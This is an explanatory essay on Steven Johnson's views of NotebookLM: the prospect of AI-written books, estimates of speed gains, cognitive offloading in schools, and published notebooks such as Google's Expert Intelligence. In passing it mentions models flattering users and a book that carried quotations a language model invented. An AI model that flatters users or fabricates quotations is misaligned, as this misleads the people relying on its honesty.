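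Pierce's two years ended in September 2026, and by then parts of the one-click book existed. Dan Cohen, a historian who writes about AI and scholarship, describes a paper-writing assistant called Gatsbi that can "auto-draft" a paper. He writes that the makers of such tools talk about collaboration, but "the amount of 'you' seems to shrink" on a closer look.

Currier (2026), a blog on copyright, quotes a *Washington Post* column from June in which Tom Zeller Jr. lists three problems with AI in trade publishing. *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and knowledge, contained made-up quotations that its author had apparently pasted from a language model. A prizewinning story in *Granta* appeared to be machine-written. Hachette cancelled the American edition of the novel *Shy Girl* over similar allegations.

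If those suspicions are right, AI-written prose is already good enough to get past professional editors. The invented quotations would discredit a work of history, but they are a poor guide to what the best software can do, since Codex and Claude Code made no quotation errors in the test on the Spanish plume. An AI-written book that is accurate and readable, if not very original, seems much closer than Johnson's answer implies.

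Johnson's argument works only if the one-click book has to be as good as one of his. Plenty of readers would settle for a decent, much cheaper account of the Gold Rush, and software could write one without being superintelligent or requiring anyone to restructure society. Authors could lose much of their income well before the larger problems he describes arrive, and those who write competent, unspectacular books would probably lose it first.

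## What does Johnson expect AI to do to learning and knowledge work?

Johnson thinks a tool built for one author's research will also suit lawyers, students and companies, because they share his problem. At the Freethink event in May 2025, Peter Leyden asked how far his experience with books applied to other knowledge workers. Johnson answered that combining information scattered across many documents, or across "300 open tabs", is a huge part of knowledge work in any field. In NotebookLM's early days, people kept asking whether it was for students or for authors, and telling his team to choose one. The team didn't want to, because it thought the market was much bigger than either group.

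Many kinds of people have since taken up the tool. In 2024 Johnson thought college users were probably the largest community. Woodward mentions business owners who use it to make onboarding material. According to Johnson, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig built his constitutional law course around 110 notebooks on the cases in the syllabus, and students added oral arguments and newspaper reports to them.

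This shows that many jobs include the kind of work Johnson describes, but it gives little indication of how much of each job that work takes up. A lawyer also has to calm a client and guess what a judge will accept, and she can't upload most of what she needs for that. How much the tool speeds her up depends heavily on how much of her job is the kind of work Johnson describes.

### How much faster?

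Johnson has estimated several times how much time the software saves. He usually compares a task he has watched it do with a guess about how long the task would have taken by hand.

| Date | Task | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Index of emotional moments in the NASA interviews | 40 hours | 45 seconds |
| September 2024 | First draft of common questions for new employees | 4 hours | 45 seconds |
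| May 2025 | Ordering and summarising French letters to Benjamin Franklin | "Like a week?" | 10 seconds |
| June 2026 | First look at whether an idea for a book is worth pursuing | Months | Minutes |

Future Around & Find Out titled a segment of its June 2026 interview with Johnson "Four weeks of research in 14 minutes", a phrase that may not be his.

Taken literally, the NASA figures mean the software was 3,200 times faster. Johnson rounded this down to a thousand on The Vergecast, but neither number includes the time needed to check the result. If a researcher spent four hours opening the citations and reading the passages around them, the job would still be about ten times faster.

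On stage, Leyden recalled Johnson telling him earlier that NotebookLM made him 10 to 100 times more productive at writing a book. Johnson explained that he had meant only certain parts of the process, such as keeping a timeline straight. Speeding up only those parts has a much smaller effect on the whole book. To use invented numbers, if a book takes 1,000 hours, 200 of them spent on timelines and searches, and software does that part 100 times faster, the 200 hours shrink to 2. The whole book then takes 802 hours, which makes the author about 1.25 times faster. Even faster software would hardly help, because the other 800 hours remain.

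Leyden also asked whether people could start calculating that knowledge workers would become two or three times as productive. Johnson did not give a figure. To double a worker's output on the same tasks, the software would have to halve the total time they take, including any time added for checking. Only comparing whole jobs with and without the tool, rather than timing one impressive search, can establish whether that happens.

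Johnson's better argument for large gains is that people will take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In the late 1990s he wondered whether ant colonies had anything in common with cities, and it took him months of library visits and book orders to become confident that the idea was worth exploring. The idea became his book *Emergence*. He says most people can't spend months on a hunch that will probably fail, so they do nothing with it. Now he can get an overview of the existing thinking in minutes and save his serious reading for the promising hunches.

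My worked example misses this benefit, since it assumes a fixed amount of work.

But the more original a hunch is, the less existing thinking the software can find for its overview. A writer who gets a thin overview could then drop an original idea that deserved months of work.

### Understanding and the appearance of it

On The Vergecast, Johnson said the tool will greatly help people who want to understand something and want "that understanding be in your brain". He said people who only want to look as if they understand will eventually get help with that too, and that it then matters how often people benefit from bluffing.

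Johnson thought that employees who let AI do their reading and writing wouldn't get away with it for long. He imagined one who never reads the boss's emails but puts them into a model and sends back whatever comes out. Eventually the boss talks to him, finds that he has learned nothing and fires him. This argument depends on someone questioning the employee when he can't use the software to answer. That is believable in an office where people talk to each other, but less so where a manager sees only finished reports or has a model summarise those as well.

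Johnson called school the "tricky" case because it can give students an incentive to bluff. A teacher who grades only the finished paper may never have the kind of conversation that exposes a bluffing employee. In 2024, part of Johnson's answer was NotebookLM's design, which kept the original text in view and offered a study guide with review questions, a short quiz, essay topics and a glossary instead of a finished essay.

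Less than two weeks after the Vergecast episode, Mishra (2024), an educator, worried in *NotebookLM's Viral Secret* that NotebookLM's podcasts gave people a convenient way to avoid the "hard work" of engaging with a text, and that such realistic voices made the content harder to judge critically. Some people do like to learn by listening, as Johnson says, but that doesn't mean they learn more that way, and they can enjoy a ten-minute conversation without having to work anything out.

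### Cognitive uploading

In spring 2026 the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a default policy close to banning AI. Students may use it to find sources, but they may not use it to outline, draft, revise or edit work for credit, or upload course readings to it. Johnson agreed that restrictions make sense in exams but objected to the assumption that any use of AI means less thinking. He preferred the system at his old high school, where teachers mark assignments green for free use, yellow for feedback and editing suggestions, or red for no AI.

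Berkeley's worry is usually called cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, with the risk of learning less or losing skill. Johnson accepts the risk but points out that calculators and library search engines also take over mental work, and he thinks people are better off for it. He calls using AI to put more knowledge into one's own mind "cognitive uploading". He came up with the phrase during the June 2026 interview, almost as a joke, after trying "cognitive onboarding". The term covers both material a student has been told to learn and ideas she didn't know to look for.

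His essay recommends these practices:

- Plan with the AI which sources to read in full and which only to consult, and let it search for more.
- Read and annotate the essential sources yourself, asking about passages you find difficult.
- Take a quiz generated from the text, then use the explanation of each wrong answer to return to the original passage.
- Choose your own approach and outline, and ask "what am I missing?"
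- Write the draft yourself, using the AI as a fact-checker and editor.
- Ask it to argue against you.
- Let it do the early research on a hunch, and study the promising ones properly.

The quiz looks like the most useful of these, because the student has to commit to an answer before she gets any help. But the model chooses the questions, so a point it has missed won't come up.

Asking for counter-arguments goes back to one of the first prototypes Johnson's team built, a feature called "Contrarian" that criticized whatever paragraph the user had written. It is also his answer to the flattery he complained about in 2025. He says users who want the model to find weaknesses in their argument should ask it to. This should produce objections, but a model told to object will find fault with good ideas too, and the student still has to decide which objections matter.

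### Are good intentions enough?

Johnson said in 2024 that he wasn't concerned about people who came to the tool with good intentions. There is reason to be concerned about them, because people tend to forget what they offload, whatever their motive. In a New Scientist article on offloading, a researcher named Richmond uses the example of a shopping list, which improves accuracy and frees the mind for harder things. But "when you've offloaded something, you almost kind of mentally delete it", she says.

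People can also be wrong about whether they are learning. The blogger Collins points to a post by Ashe Vazquez Nuñez about students of the board game Go who use AI "under the illusion they are learning". This is an observation about one group, not an experiment, but it describes sincere students who wrongly think they understand, a group Johnson's division leaves out.

Even a well-intentioned user can want rules to stick to. One reader commented under Johnson's essay that they had worked with Claude on a "learning mode" that asks what they think a passage means instead of summarising it. They sometimes found the questions annoying but planned to keep going.

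By 2026 Johnson had moved some way towards this view. He said the harder question was how to encourage or enforce good use, and he took seriously the argument that most students will have AI write the whole essay if a school allows any use of it. He thought this was probably too cynical, or at least premature, because what looks inevitable in new software often turns out to be the result of bad design. He also said the people building these products have a duty to steer students towards deeper learning.

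Johnson "truly" believes that his approach would, overall, produce better learning than students achieved before AI. He cites no experiment for this. The most relevant experiments test students later without the software, because a better paper written with AI could reflect more learning or just more help. It also matters whether students could use the tool as they liked. A trial that supervised every step could show that Johnson's method works when students follow it, but they may not follow it when unsupervised.

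Johnson (2026) offers a different defence in *Notebooks And The Extended Mind*. He draws on a theory, associated with the philosopher David Chalmers, that the tools people think with, from fingers to language models, are extensions of their thinking. On that view, a fact kept in a notebook isn't really lost. The idea is attractive, but it fits poorly with Johnson's 2024 standard of having the understanding in one's brain. A lawyer can rely on her notebook at her desk, but when a judge asks her something unexpected, she may have only what she remembers.

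### Publishing a notebook

Johnson also expects people to publish notebooks. The eight featured notebooks of July 2025 were the first serious attempt at this. They included Arthur Brooks's columns, Eric Topol's work on staying healthy in old age, a guide to Yellowstone, and Shakespeare's plays and sonnets. Johnson told TWiT that the most visited was the one made with *The Economist*, followed by a collection of quarterly earnings reports from 50 large companies. Leo Laporte said that people publicly shared 140,000 notebooks in the first month after Google allowed it.

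Johnson used the Shakespeare notebook to show how a reader might explore a large body of work without starting at page one. The software had drawn a map of themes, and clicking on "social status" sent the model a question, which it answered with references to the plays. Johnson had doubted that such maps would help people understand the material until clicking a label could send a question.

In the same interview, Johnson said he would like users to be able to put together a "brain trust" of three or four experts and consult their collected work for help with a project. The next day he published a newsletter post called "Magic Cards and Knowledge Bottles". "Knowledge bottles" was his team's early name for expertise that people could buy and use inside a notebook.

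His own books showed why this was difficult. In *Introducing Expert Intelligence*, Johnson (2026) explained that he had made a public notebook from about 30,000 words of his articles on innovation. Three of his books contained another quarter of a million words on the subject, carefully edited and fact-checked, but he could add them only by giving them away. He remarked that his publishers and agents "might have had a word to say about that".

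Expert Intelligence, the August 2026 feature for books bought on Google Play, solves part of the problem. Johnson and Houghteling give the example of a manager who uses Kim Scott's *Radical Candor* to get help with a difficult conversation. Another reader might combine her journal with a book on menopause. More than 15 authors, including Steven Pinker and Michael Pollan, have helped make notebooks to accompany their books. Android Authority noted that readers can put several titles in one notebook, so a simple version of the brain trust now exists.

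Readers still buy an ordinary ebook rather than a book sold as a notebook, and only selected titles work with the feature. Google plans to add textbooks, business research and subscriptions to other publications, and to bring the feature to its Gemini app and Search.

Johnson said in 2024 that dipping in and out of a book through conversation would be "terrible" for a novel or for the kind of narrative history he sometimes writes, but he thought it would work for advice and books of ideas. The launch examples are mostly advice.

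Johnson says the talks with authors, publishers and educators took about a year. He says the new freedoms for readers required restrictions on training, sharing and attribution, as well as payment for authors and publishers. Rights holders would have the most to lose on those points. Requiring each collaborator to buy a copy addresses the sharing of whole books, but it leaves open whether a reader who can question one advice book will buy more or fewer of the others. Google expects the feature to help authors find new readers, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

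Publishing a notebook can also make errors harder to correct. Google (2026) now lets owners allow other people to copy a notebook along with its sources, but the copies don't receive later changes. If an author removes a bad source from the original, it stays in any copies already made.

### A billion users?

In September 2024, David Pierce asked Johnson whether everybody could have an everyday use for NotebookLM. Johnson wasn't sure about everybody, every day, but he thought it "pretty plausible" that within five years a billion people would be using some variation of an AI that is expert in information they had chosen themselves, such as their journals or their company's history.

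In July 2026 Woodward said that more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations used NotebookLM, but did not say how recently they had used it. To reach a billion by September 2029, the number of people would have to double about every seven and a half months, which seems unlikely for NotebookLM alone.

Johnson's forecast was broader than one product, however. He has acknowledged that other companies' models also accept documents and instructions to stick to them, and Google is putting notebooks into its Gemini app and Search. The forecast is about people who keep a collection of their own material and go back to it, and they could reach a billion even if most of them never open NotebookLM. The total number of people who use AI assistants is the wrong figure to compare with it, because many of them may only ask general questions. Someone who uploads a single contract and never returns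 may not count either.
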